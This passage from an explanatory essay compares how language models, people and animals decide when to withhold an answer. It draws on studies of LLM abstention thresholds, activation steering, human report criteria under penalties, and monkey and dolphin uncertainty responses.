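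Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt did not mention a threshold. GPT-4o got 30.0 percent right and 13.4 percent wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7 to 69.1 percent, a small gain given that it skipped more than half the questions. If its best guesses had stayed the same as in Phase 1, it would have answered about 60 percent of the skipped questions correctly.

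Kumaran and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of abstaining at each level of Phase 1 confidence. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence level at which that probability is 50 percent, which they estimated at about 77 percent for GPT-4o. The curve slopes gently, with a spread of 20 points, so at 97 percent confidence GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time.

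The 77 percent figure is less certain than the fact that abstention falls as confidence rises, because the exact value depends on which other variables are in the fit. The paper's supplement also lists the coefficients of a simpler curve, with confidence as its only input. That curve passes 50 percent at a confidence of about 56 percent (2.746/4.871).

The other three models also abstained more when they were less confident, but their thresholds differed widely. The last column below gives the penalty for a mistake that would make each implicit threshold the best one under the payoff formula.

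| Model | Right in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 0.6 |

These penalties could have arisen without anyone setting them. Gemma behaved as if the penalty for a mistake were smaller than the reward for a right answer, and GPT-4o as if the penalty were about three times the reward. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 percent of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

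The researchers also tested whether the models were reacting to the type of question. For each question, they recorded its difficulty (measured by running GPT-4o on it 20 times with the options shuffled), how closely it matched text on Wikipedia, and its topic. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as much influence on abstention as any of these. That counts against the idea that GPT-4o had merely learned to avoid certain topics. But even with every variable included, the curve explained only a modest part of the variation, scoring 0.139 on a scale where 0 means that the inputs do not help at all.

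In all four models, the confidence they stated in words helped predict abstention even after accounting for the confidence calculated from probabilities, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that abstention draws on a second assessment of the answer, as well as on the strength of the evidence for each option. They also found that Gemma's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) just before it answered in Phase 1 predicted its later abstentions better than both measures of confidence did. They do not know what the extra information is. It could be a richer form of confidence or some tendency to abstain that is unrelated to confidence.

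### Raising and lowering confidence from inside

Phases 1 and 2 show a correlation, and Phase 3 was a test of cause. The researchers used activation steering, a technique that adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it works. It requires access to the inside of the model, so they used Gemma, whose parameters are public. The procedure was as follows:

1. They collected questions from Phase 2 that Gemma had answered correctly.
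2. For each question they computed a margin, the probability of Gemma's best option minus the probability of option 5, which meant abstaining.
3. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions with high margins, did the same for 25 with low margins, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a pattern that points from low confidence towards high.
4. They added this pattern, or its reverse, while Gemma answered 500 other questions, at several strengths and in several layers.

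Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these questions. It abstained on 66.5 percent when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2 percent in the low-confidence setting to 53.7 percent in the high-confidence setting. Steering added no knowledge, so most of the change was in how readily Gemma answered.

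Either of two changes could have produced this. The pattern might have raised Gemma's confidence while the threshold stayed put, or it might have lowered the threshold while the confidence stayed put. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate them with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate variables. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real options, and 26 percent to a change of policy, meaning a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The remainder passed through neither variable. (Shares from this type of model do not add up exactly.)

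The 67 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure of confidence overlaps with the decision it is meant to explain. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than each of the four real answers. The "shift of confidence" is the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of option 5. Anything that made Gemma less inclined to choose option 5, including a lower threshold, would therefore appear as increased confidence. The probabilities of the five options must sum to 1, so lowering one raises the others. The steering pattern has the same ambiguity, because the researchers built it from the same margin. A pattern built from Phase 1, which had no fifth option, would have avoided this, but they followed the usual practice of building the pattern from the situation where they would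 apply it.

Phase 3 shows that something inside Gemma influences how readily it answers, and that changing it changes the abstention rate smoothly over a wide range. It is much less clear whether that thing is confidence or a threshold. In a model like version C, which may have no separate comparison step, there may be no correct answer.

### Stating the threshold

In Phase 4 the prompt contained a threshold, as in version B. It instructed the model to rate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that an all-knowing "oracle" model would judge its answer correct. The model was to give its answer if the rating was above the threshold, and to reply with a 5, the option for asking the oracle, if it was below. The researchers ran the 1,000 questions at eleven thresholds from 0 to 100 percent.

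The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's Phase 1 confidence had about equal influence on whether it abstained. A curve based on both explained more than twice as much of the variation as one based on the threshold alone. So GPT-4o was combining the threshold in the prompt with something that varied with its own chance of being right.

It did not simply compare the two, however. Kumaran and colleagues describe each model's rule by a scale and a shift:

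stated threshold at which the model abstains half the time = shift + scale × confidence

The scale is the number of points of stated threshold that one point of confidence offsets. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so that at a confidence of 80 percent it would be indifferent when the stated threshold was 80. The four models did this instead:

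| Model | Shift | Scale | Stated threshold at which the model is indifferent at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 54% |

If the prompt tells GPT-4o to answer when it is more than 46 percent confident, and it is 80 percent confident, it will decline about half the time. Its scale of 1.80 gives confidence nearly twice the weight of the stated threshold, but its large negative shift more than cancels this. Taken literally, the formula implies that GPT-4o would usually abstain when its confidence is below about 54 percent, even if the prompt set the threshold at zero. Of the models in the table, DeepSeek comes closest to following the instruction. These calculations leave out the difficulty of the question, which would raise DeepSeek's figure by about 20 points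 for an average question.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the deviations arise because the models weight mistakes and unnecessary abstentions unequally. Some of the caution may have a simpler explanation. The prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle, which by definition knew every answer, so asking every time would produce the most right answers. A model that leaned towards asking would be disobeying the stated threshold, but its choice would not be unreasonable.

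They also conclude that a stated threshold changes the decision and leaves the underlying confidence largely unchanged, because Phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. Their evidence does not rule out that the threshold changes confidence too, because the Phase 1 measurements came from a different prompt and could not change when the threshold did. If a strict instruction lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount on every question, the Phase 1 measurements would still predict which questions it declined.

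Gemma's results depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the stated threshold reached 80 percent, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. Thirteen of them made Gemma abstain more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate in the main experiment. This is a fair way to test whether Gemma can follow a threshold under some wording, but it doesn't show how often Gemma would do so under an ordinary user's wording.

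### Consequences for versions B and C

An engineer who builds version B by typing 0.8 into the prompt will not necessarily get a threshold of 0.8. Suppose GPT-4o is 97 percent confident of "Helsinki" and the prompt states a threshold of 80 percent. According to its fitted rule, it would still abstain about half the time, though the rule comes from obscure questions and may not hold for one this easy. If the engineer wants GPT-4o to be indifferent between answering and abstaining at 80 percent confidence, she has to write 46 percent, and she would need a different number for Qwen. Engineers therefore have to find the prompt's number by testing the model, as they do with the 0.90 in the wrapper. The prompt's number differs from the wrapper's because the model combines it with its own confidence, in a way that depends on its training.

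Version C gets more limited support. The same Phase 2 prompt produced implicit thresholds from 38 to 77 percent, and no threshold worth measuring in Llama, so the differences must come from the models themselves. But the prompt was far from neutral and may have affected the levels. It urged the models to be very careful, added that it was better to be safe than sorry, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. If GPT-4o had taken the warning to mean that one question in five was a trick, an answer it would have held with 77 percent confidence in Phase 1 would have warranted only about 62 percent in Phase 2. Part of what looks like a high threshold may therefore be a sensible response to misleading information. A second, neutral prompt would have helped to separate the effect of training from the effect of the wording.

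The experiment also does not identify what in training produced the differences. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the weighting of mistakes and abstentions comes from the training objectives, from reinforcement learning on human feedback or from something else. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) also write that it is unclear how post-training shapes metacognitive abilities. The proof that a penalty of 4 makes 0.8 the best threshold establishes what training rewards, but a trained model may not behave that way. One could test this by training copies of the same model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and measuring whether their implicit thresholds settle near 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Comparing a model before and after post-training, with the same prompt, would also be informative.

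The four models are no longer the newest, and they replied with a single digit, without the long reasoning that many later models do before answering. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention also rises with a stated threshold in GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This does not replicate the earlier study, because they did not measure each model's confidence before offering it the option to abstain. The newer models answered too often when mistakes were heavily penalised, while GPT-4o, on Kumaran and colleagues' measurements, abstained too often. The tasks also differed, since the original SimpleQA requires a model to recall an answer and the multiple-choice version lets it recognise one. Researchers would need to give older and newer models the same questions in the same form to tell whether newer training has lowered the threshold or the models are just more overconfident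 when they have to produce the answer themselves.

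## How do instructions and payoffs set the thresholds people use?

Psychologists told people the penalty for a wrong answer and recorded which answers they withheld, long before anyone tried this with language models. The experimenter sets the penalty, yet few of us would say that the experimenter withheld the answer. Version B of the quiz system also gets its threshold from someone else. Either its "I don't know" is as much the model's own as a person's decision to withhold an answer is that person's own, or people bring something to the task that the model lacks.

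### From payoffs to a criterion

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how a person decides whether to report something she remembers:

1. She searches her memory and settles on her best candidate answer.
2. She assesses the probability that this answer is right.
3. She compares the probability with a criterion, gives the answer if the probability reaches it, and otherwise keeps quiet.

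The threshold people use depends on the payoffs, which can be explicit, like a fine for each mistake, or implicit. A witness in court faces no set fine for each mistake, but she has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. So before she replies that she doesn't remember, she has to weigh the risk of leaving something out against the risk of saying something false.

On this account, a person can do badly because her confidence is a poor guide to which of her answers are right, because her decisions don't follow her confidence closely, or because her criterion is too high or too low for the payoffs. The wrapper in version A always follows the confidence, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a person's decisions, or version B's, do the same.

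Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) point out that people control how precise their answers are as well as which ones to give. Someone who is unsure when the minor poet was born can say "some time in the 1820s", which is less informative than a single year but more likely to be right. None of the four quiz systems can adjust the precision of its answers.

A stricter criterion makes a person's answers more reliable, but she gives fewer right ones. Suppose her confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a criterion of *c*, the share of her answers that are right is (1 + *c*)/2, and the share of all questions she answers correctly is (1 − *c*²)/2. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.5 increases the share of her answers that are right from 50 to 75 percent, but she answers only 37.5 percent of all questions correctly, down from 50. At 0.9, the shares are 95 and 9.5 percent. Koriat and Goldsmith's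 simulations show the same pattern, in which each further gain in reliability reduces the number of right answers by more than the last.

### What students did when mistakes cost more

Koriat and Goldsmith tested their account on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students recalled the answers and others chose from five options. In the first phase, everyone answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated the chance that each answer was right. In the second phase, they took the same test again but could leave questions blank. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on language models begins the same way.

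In the second phase, each right answer earned one shekel. For some students a wrong answer cost one shekel, and for others it cost ten. The first group's payment depended on a random sample of 15 questions and the second group's on every answer they gave. The researchers promised that anyone who lost more than they won would not have to pay.

Nobody told the students what threshold to use. To estimate each student's threshold, Koriat and Goldsmith tested each of her confidence ratings as a possible threshold and kept the one that best separated the answers she gave from those she withheld. These thresholds correctly sorted 92 percent of the responses.

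| Test | Cost of a mistake | Best threshold under the payoff formula | Estimated criterion | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76.4% |
| Recall | 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 88.1% |
| Five options | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 84.4% |
| Five options | 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 91.1% |

The students who faced the larger penalty were stricter. Their criterion averaged 0.84, compared with 0.61 for the others, and they answered 26.9 questions on average instead of 30.9. They also happened to know more, getting 57.3 percent right in the first phase against 52.5 percent. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the answers given were right 88.7 percent of the time under the larger penalty and 81.4 percent under the smaller one. But students facing the larger penalty answered only 39.1 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with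 44.6 percent for the others, or about three fewer right answers each. Since each mistake lost them ten shekels, preventing even one would more than make up for this.

The students' decisions followed their confidence closely. Koriat and Goldsmith used gamma, a measure of how well two rankings agree (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). Gamma between a student's confidence in an answer and her decision to give it averaged 0.97 in recall and 0.93 with five options. Gamma between her confidence and whether the answer was right was only 0.87 and 0.68. So the students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide.

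On another of the researchers' measures, confidence accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the students' decisions in recall and 67 percent with five options. For GPT-4o, confidence and every other variable that Kumaran and colleagues recorded explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention. The measures differ, and students who had just rated an answer may have wanted to act consistently with the rating, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the students' decisions depended more closely on their confidence than GPT-4o's did.

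### Did they find the best threshold?

Overall, the students' criterion rose by 0.23 between the two penalties, a little over half the 0.41 rise that the payoff formula gives. In one of the four groups, though, the average criterion matched the formula exactly.

The estimates are also upper bounds. Suppose a student used only the ratings 0.6 and 0.9, gave all the answers she rated 0.9 and withheld the rest. The method puts her criterion at 0.9, but any criterion between 0.6 and 0.9 would have produced the same decisions. The true averages are therefore probably lower than those in the table. If so, the 0.71 for the five-option group is less excessive than it looks, but the shortfall from 0.91 under the larger penalty is greater.

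Some of that shortfall may have been sensible. Consider a student facing the larger penalty who thinks she has won 4 shekels so far and is 85 percent sure of her next answer. Under the official payoffs, giving it loses 0.65 shekels on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 10). But nobody has to pay losses, so a mistake can cost her only the 4 shekels she has. If this is the last question, she should answer, because doing so gains her 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 shekels on average. In general, with *W* shekels at risk, where *W* is less than 10, her best threshold is *W*/(1 + *W*). That is 0.80 with 4 shekels and zero with nothing to lose.

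The limit on losses probably mattered to many of the students facing the larger penalty. In the recall group, they gave about 23 right answers and two or three wrong ones each, so a typical student finished near zero. The limit would have mattered much less to the other students, because a mistake cost them only one shekel and most would have had that much. It therefore helps to explain why the criteria under the larger penalty were below 0.91, but not why the five-option group's criterion under the smaller penalty was well above 0.50. Koriat and Goldsmith didn't ask the students how they had reasoned. A criterion of 0.91 is too strict a standard for judging the students, but Koriat and Goldsmith also worked out the criterion that would have earned each student the most, given her actual ratings. They say the students did relatively well by this standard, but don't give the figures.

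In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. For a participant who had won 20 units, the best threshold for one more answer would therefore have been 20/21, or about 0.95. A quarter of the participants under this rule gave no wrong answers.

Factors other than payoffs also affected the criterion. According to the formula, it should make no difference whether a student recalls an answer or picks it from five options, but those who picked were stricter. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, where a mistake cost one shekel, people who first had to answer every question used an average criterion of 0.75 once they could leave blanks, compared with 0.56 for people who could leave blanks from the start. The difference came mostly from one type of question, and Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that a round of forced answers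 may make people more selective afterwards.

That experiment also included deceptive questions, which lead many people to a confident wrong answer. For example, people often say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.90 on ordinary questions but 0.26 on deceptive ones. The 30 participants still used their confidence to decide which answers to give, with about the same criterion for both kinds of question (0.68 and 0.63). Of the answers they gave, 75 percent were right on ordinary questions and only 21 percent on deceptive ones, which produces a net loss when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer. Their monitoring had failed, although their control worked as usual. Nobody would conclude that someone else was responsible for their answers, so a language model's poor results are not in themselves a reason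 to deny that its control is its own.

### Penalties in a real exam

In *No Special K!* (2007), Philip Higham gave people questions from the SAT, which used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and took off either 0.25 or 4 points for each mistake. With five options and a quarter-point deduction, blind guessing gains nothing on average, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. The payoff formula therefore gives a best threshold of 0.20, the chance of a lucky guess, so a candidate who can rule out even one option should answer. With a 4-point deduction, the best threshold is 0.80, as in the quiz.

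Higham collected confidence ratings in his second experiment and concluded that candidates do not simply know an answer or pick at random, as the quarter-point rule suggests. Performance fitted better with a model in which people's confidence in their right answers and in their wrong answers forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. In this model, a criterion can lie anywhere along the confidence scale, and moving it always changes which answers the person gives. If candidates only knew or guessed, the size of the penalty would matter very little once it was large enough to stop blind guessing, because there would be no half-known answers for a stricter criterion to screen out.

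Higham offers an analysis based on signal detection theory as an alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's framework. Koriat and Goldsmith had objected that the usual version of the theory merges how much a person remembers with how well she judges her own answers. Higham avoids this by looking only at how well people separate their own right answers from their wrong ones. The two accounts differ on how to measure monitoring, but both treat the criterion as a separate quantity, the one a penalty is supposed to move.

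### Different people under the same payoffs

Averages do not show how much people differ. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) tested recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has seen something before. Participants looked at 100 faces for 0.3 seconds each and then judged 200 faces as old or new. Each right answer earned 5 cents. In one block, participants were fined 10 cents for calling a new face old and nothing for calling an old face new. If *p* is the probability that a face is old, the answer "old" earns 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average and "new" earns 5(1 − *p*), so "old" is the better answer only when *p* is above 0.75. In another block, the fine applied only to calling an old face new, which lowers the cut-off to 0.25. The instructions explained the fine before each block.

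Thirty-nine people completed ten sessions of this within six weeks, and other groups did versions with different tasks and ways of inducing a shift. Some people shifted their criterion a long way between blocks and others barely moved it. These differences were stable over time and across tasks. Layher and colleagues could not explain them by personality, motivation, how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, or performance on other cognitive tests.

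These results build on earlier work. The psychologists Kantner and Lindsay proposed in 2012 that a person's criterion is a stable trait, because some people regularly call an item familiar on weak evidence and others regularly demand strong evidence. In the same year, Aminoff and co-authors told people that either 70 or 30 percent of the test items would be old. On average, people seemed to match their rate of "old" answers to these percentages. But some individuals almost always answered "old" in one condition and almost never in the other, which is close to the best policy when memory is weak, while others answered "old" equally often in both. How far people shifted their criterion with words correlated at 0.58 with how far they shifted it with faces. Memory accuracy for words and for faces correlated much more weakly, at 0.07 and 0.22 in the two conditions.

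Choosing between "old" and "new" is different from leaving a question blank, and someone who is cautious about recognizing faces may still be bold in a quiz. But the results support the general point that the same payoffs do not produce the same criterion in everyone.

Layher and colleagues think that people who hardly shift their thresholds are able to but unwilling. Their evidence is that the same people set very strict standards when asked to mark which answers they were highly confident about. But "unwilling" may be too strong, because these people might not see that a fine is a reason to apply those standards. This reading fits the researchers' finding that confidence ratings were unrelated to how far people shifted unless the instructions told them to give particular answers only when highly confident. People given only a fine have to infer that rule themselves.

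### The argument from human parity

In all these experiments someone else set the payoffs, which determined the best threshold, yet we still regard the withheld answers as the participants' own. So an outside source for the threshold is not enough to make the control someone else's. If an engineer writes 0.8 into version B's prompt, that doesn't by itself show that version B's abstentions belong to the engineer. This comparison with people answers one objection to treating the control as the model's own, but it leaves open whether the participants have something else that makes the control theirs and that the model lacks.

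Koriat and Goldsmith's students had to work out a criterion from a fine, whereas version B is told its criterion. But if a teacher told a student to answer only when she was more than 80 percent sure, we would still regard the blanks she left as her own choice. The difference matters more for designing experiments, because a researcher who wanted to match the students' task would have to give a model the payoffs without the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' scheme states both, so it can't be used to test whether a model would find the right threshold unaided.

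Perhaps the students' control was theirs because they understood the payoffs. They were told once what the penalty for a mistake would be and behaved accordingly, with no practice. Layher and colleagues describe a contrasting experiment by Han and Dobbins, in which the feedback in a memory test secretly rewarded one type of mistake, either calling new items old or missing old ones. Participants gradually shifted their criterion towards the rewarded mistake without knowing it. Their answers were still their own, although they understood nothing about the payoffs, but we would hesitate to say that they had adjusted the criterion themselves. Understanding therefore seems to matter more for owning a change of criterion than for owning each answer.

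Judging by behaviour, a language model given a stated threshold has some of this understanding. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o took account of both the number in its prompt and its own confidence, but Gemma did so only under some wordings. If a student ignored a fine until someone rephrased it, we would wonder whether she had understood it. But being forced to answer in an earlier round also shifted people's criteria, and we don't conclude that they misunderstood the fine. A better test would be whether the model drew consequences that the prompt did not mention. For example, if a model understood the payoffs and was told that its score could not fall below zero, it should be more willing to answer when its score was low.

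Version B can adjust within one session, as Layher's participants did when they changed their answers from one block to the next. (Each of Koriat and Goldsmith's students faced only one penalty, so their experiment shows a difference between groups rather than adjustment within a session.) If someone changes the number in Version B's prompt, its abstentions can change with the next question. But quick adjustment can't be what makes control one's own, since a thermostat adjusts as soon as somebody turns the dial.

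Differences between people do not seem to make their thresholds more their own than a language model's. If one student leaves 10 questions blank and another leaves 30 under the same fine, the difference must come from the students. But the implicit thresholds that Kumaran and colleagues estimated for language models also varied widely under a single prompt. Two copies of GPT-4o would have the same threshold, unlike two students, but it is hard to see why having a double should make an act less one's own. A decision can also be one's own without being unusual, since each student would still have decided for herself which questions to leave blank even if every student had used a criterion of exactly 0.91.

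A participant can also walk out, or stay and answer every question because she enjoys guessing. A threshold can be her own without the freedom to leave, since a pupil in a compulsory exam still decides which questions to leave blank. The ability to disregard the payoffs seems more likely to be essential. Layher and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that the study phase of an image-memory test had malfunctioned, then tested them anyway with instructions that favoured one answer. With nothing to remember, the best policy was to give that answer every time, yet many did not. They may have relied on irrelevant details of the images, or felt that a memory test obliged them to vary their answers. Either way, they acted on their own idea of what the task required.

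It is much less certain whether a model can do anything like this. GPT-4o abstained more than its instructions called for, but failing to follow an instruction isn't the same as refusing it. To refuse, the model would have to depart from the threshold because it saw a reason against using it. For instance, it might withhold a doubtful drug dose even though the prompt told it to answer at 10 percent confidence. If it did this consistently, and only where a wrong answer could hurt someone, the case for calling it a refusal would be fairly good. Developers may have trained it to behave this way, but people also learn from others when to refuse. Some theories of action require the agent to endorse the standard she applies, not just to be able to reject it.

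The students also had up to 60 shekels (about $30 at the time) at stake, while version B has no money at stake. The 4-point penalty is only a sentence in its prompt. If it gives a wrong birthday, the organisers subtract the points, but the model that receives the next question is unchanged. Mistakes during reinforcement learning do change the model, but that training happened before anyone wrote the prompt.

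However, people don't need a financial incentive for their control to be their own. In one of Layher and colleagues' experiments, everyone earned $10 a session regardless of their answers. Their general finding, that people differ in stable ways, held whatever the inducement was. People may have wanted to do well or to be polite to the experimenter. We could call these motives stakes too, but then it would be hard to find a person without a stake.

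In a variation on the example of the clerk who drafts replies to letters, his supervisor no longer sorts the drafts. She tells him to hold back any that he is less than 90 percent sure of, and he does. Even if he does not care what happens to the letters, we would still say that he held back a particular draft, although the rule was his supervisor's. This suggests that someone can own a single act of withholding without having a stake in the outcome. Version B is in nearly the same position, because it receives the rule and its own estimate of the answer affects what it does with that answer. But the clerk also has reasons to follow the rule, such as wanting to keep his job, and he would know what he was doing if he broke it.

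## Does a threshold learned from reward count as an animal's own control?

Experimenters can't tell an animal to hold back any answer it is less than 90 percent sure of, so they give it a way to skip a question and use food and penalties to teach it when to skip. A dolphin and many monkeys have learned to skip the questions they would probably get wrong, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did. Critics object that the rewards alone explain this behavior, so it is no evidence that the animals monitor themselves. If they are right, the same objection seems to apply to version C of the quiz system, because its threshold also came from reward.

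### Natua and Hampton's monkeys

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his co-authors published the pioneering experiment, which tested Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin at a research centre in Florida. Natua heard a tone and had to press one lever if it was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower, between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz. Tones just below 2,100 hertz were very hard to tell from it. A right answer earned a fish. A third lever replaced the tone with an easier one, so Natua could still earn his fish, and he learned to press it mostly when the tone was hard. People who took a similar test used their escape option in nearly the same way.

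Natua also slowed down, wavered between the levers, waggled his head and worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated these behaviours (Smith et al., 2019). The ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same pattern as his use of the third lever.

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton tested memory instead of hearing, with two rhesus monkeys and a touch screen. Each trial went as follows:

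1. The monkey studied a picture.
2. The picture disappeared for a delay, during which the monkey often forgot it.
3. In two thirds of the trials, the monkey then chose between taking a memory test and declining it. In the other third, it had to take the test.
4. In the test, the monkey had to touch the picture it had studied. A right answer earned its favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining earned a less attractive food for certain.

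The compulsory tests help show whether the monkeys declined at the right times. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four, so it gets 62.5 percent of the compulsory tests right. If it declines at random, it will score the same on the tests it chooses, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will get all of them right. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, reports that when Hampton lengthened the delay, the monkeys' memory got worse and they declined more often, but they remained accurate on the tests they took.

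The rewards determine the best threshold here, as the penalty does in the quiz. If the sure food is worth 60 percent as much to the monkey as its favourite, the monkey does better by taking the test only when its chance of being right is above 0.6. In other experiments, a mistake leads to a timeout, a period in which the animal cannot earn anything. Suppose a monkey earns 0.8 rewards per trial on average and a timeout lasts as long as five trials. A mistake then means missing four rewards on average, so the best threshold is 0.8, as in the quiz system.

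### What reward alone could explain

Natua would also have pressed the third lever at the right times if he had learned only which tones were poorly rewarded. Each mistake on a tone of 2,090 hertz would make the two ordinary levers less attractive when he next heard a similar tone, until the third lever was the most attractive. He would be avoiding tones of that kind without assessing his chance of being right.

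*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) examines this explanation using data from a macaque monkey called Murph. On each trial, Murph saw a box of lit pixels at one of 60 density levels and had to classify it as sparse (levels 1 to 30) or dense (31 to 60). Right answers earned food, and wrong answers led to a timeout. Murph could also skip to the next trial, which earned nothing. Over about 3,000 trials, most of the trials he skipped were near the boundary between sparse and dense.

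Smith and his co-authors fitted two models to these choices. In the reward-history model, the tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" weakens towards the middle of the scale, where mistakes are common. The tendency to skip stays constant, and the simulated monkey makes whichever response is strongest. In the confidence model, the monkey places two criteria on the scale and skips any box that seems to fall between them. The best-fitting criteria were 27.1 and 34.2. The reward-history model's predictions differed from Murph's response rates by 1.9 percentage points on average, and the confidence model's by 1.4.

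The confidence model seems to fit slightly better, but when the researchers fitted it to the reward-history model's predictions, it was off by an average of only 0.13 points. Strengthening the tendency to skip in one model has the same effect as moving the criteria apart in the other, so we cannot tell from the pattern of skipping which process produced it. Smith and colleagues conclude that editors and reviewers made a logical mistake when they rejected animal metacognition because a reward model fitted the data. They also argue that, since monkeys and people skip in nearly identical patterns, the simplest account explains both in the same way. This is less convincing, because they have just shown that different processes can produce identical patterns, though the shared ancestry of monkeys and people gives it some support.

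Peter Carruthers, who holds that metacognition requires a judgment about one's own uncertainty, raised a different objection in 2008, which Comstock (2019) describes in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*. Carruthers grants that animals have beliefs and desires of different strengths. A monkey looking at a box of middling density weakly believes that it is dense, weakly believes that it is sparse and strongly wants to avoid a timeout. The two beliefs are too close in strength for either to prevail, so the monkey gives neither answer. Carruthers calls the mechanism that holds it back a gatekeeper. The monkey's beliefs in this account are all about the box, not its own mind.

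Justin Couchman and co-authors reply that the gatekeeper assesses the results of the monkey's thinking and changes what it does next, and that this is what metacognition means. Comstock sides with Carruthers, arguing that the gatekeeper only compares strengths and is no more aware of them than a thermostat is of the temperature. The gatekeeper does roughly the same job as the wrapper in version A, and whether it counts as metacognition depends largely on how the term is defined.

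### Delayed feedback, new tasks and hidden difficulty

The reward explanation, unlike this dispute about definitions, can be tested by changing the experiment. In 2006 Smith, Michael Beran, Joshua Redford and David Washburn delayed the feedback. Their monkeys completed several trials before receiving the food and timeouts for the whole set, so the feedback didn't show which answer had earned which result. The monkeys still skipped hard trials adaptively, although skipping earned no reward.

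Delayed feedback makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn which stimuli lead to less reward. Suppose a set contains three easy trials that a monkey always gets right and one hard trial that it gets right half the time. Half of its sets end with a timeout if it answers the hard trial, and none do if it skips it. A learner that attributed a timeout to every trial in the set could gradually come to avoid hard trials. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, Le Pelley (2012) challenges a later delayed-feedback experiment by Couchman and co-authors and argues that simple reinforcement learning is enough to explain uncertainty in animals. His model updates a record of past reward for each pairing of stimulus and response.

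Such a record should be of little use in a new task with unfamiliar stimuli. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys that had learned to decline hard tests kept doing so in new kinds of test. Brown, in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, gave monkeys three new perceptual tasks, then a memory test, and then a memory test that they had to accept or decline before seeing it. Brown concluded that the results are provisional evidence that monkeys can use a general internal cue such as uncertainty.

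A critic could still say that the monkeys learned a rule about their own bodies. Comstock's example is to decline "if my arm does not move swiftly", a rule that would work in any task. Natua could have used his wavering in the same way. But relying on hesitation may itself be a form of monitoring. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an animal feels its own wavering, even though an observer can also see it, and that such behaviour contributes to the confidence people report. If monitoring means estimating how well one's answering is going, hesitation is a reasonable basis for the estimate.

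Hampton's design avoids most of these difficulties because the monkey had to choose before the test appeared, so it could not react to the look of the test pictures or to its own hesitation over them. The monkey could have used the length of the delay, which an outside observer could also measure. But among trials with the same delay, this cue could not help it pick out the ones on which it still remembered.

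Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, hid the difficulty of the test in another way. Monkeys saw five pictures in succession and then had to say which of two had come first. They were less accurate, and more likely to avoid the test, when the two pictures had appeared close together in the sequence. Nothing on the screen during the test showed how far apart the pictures had been, so that information had to come from memory.

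### Where the debate stands

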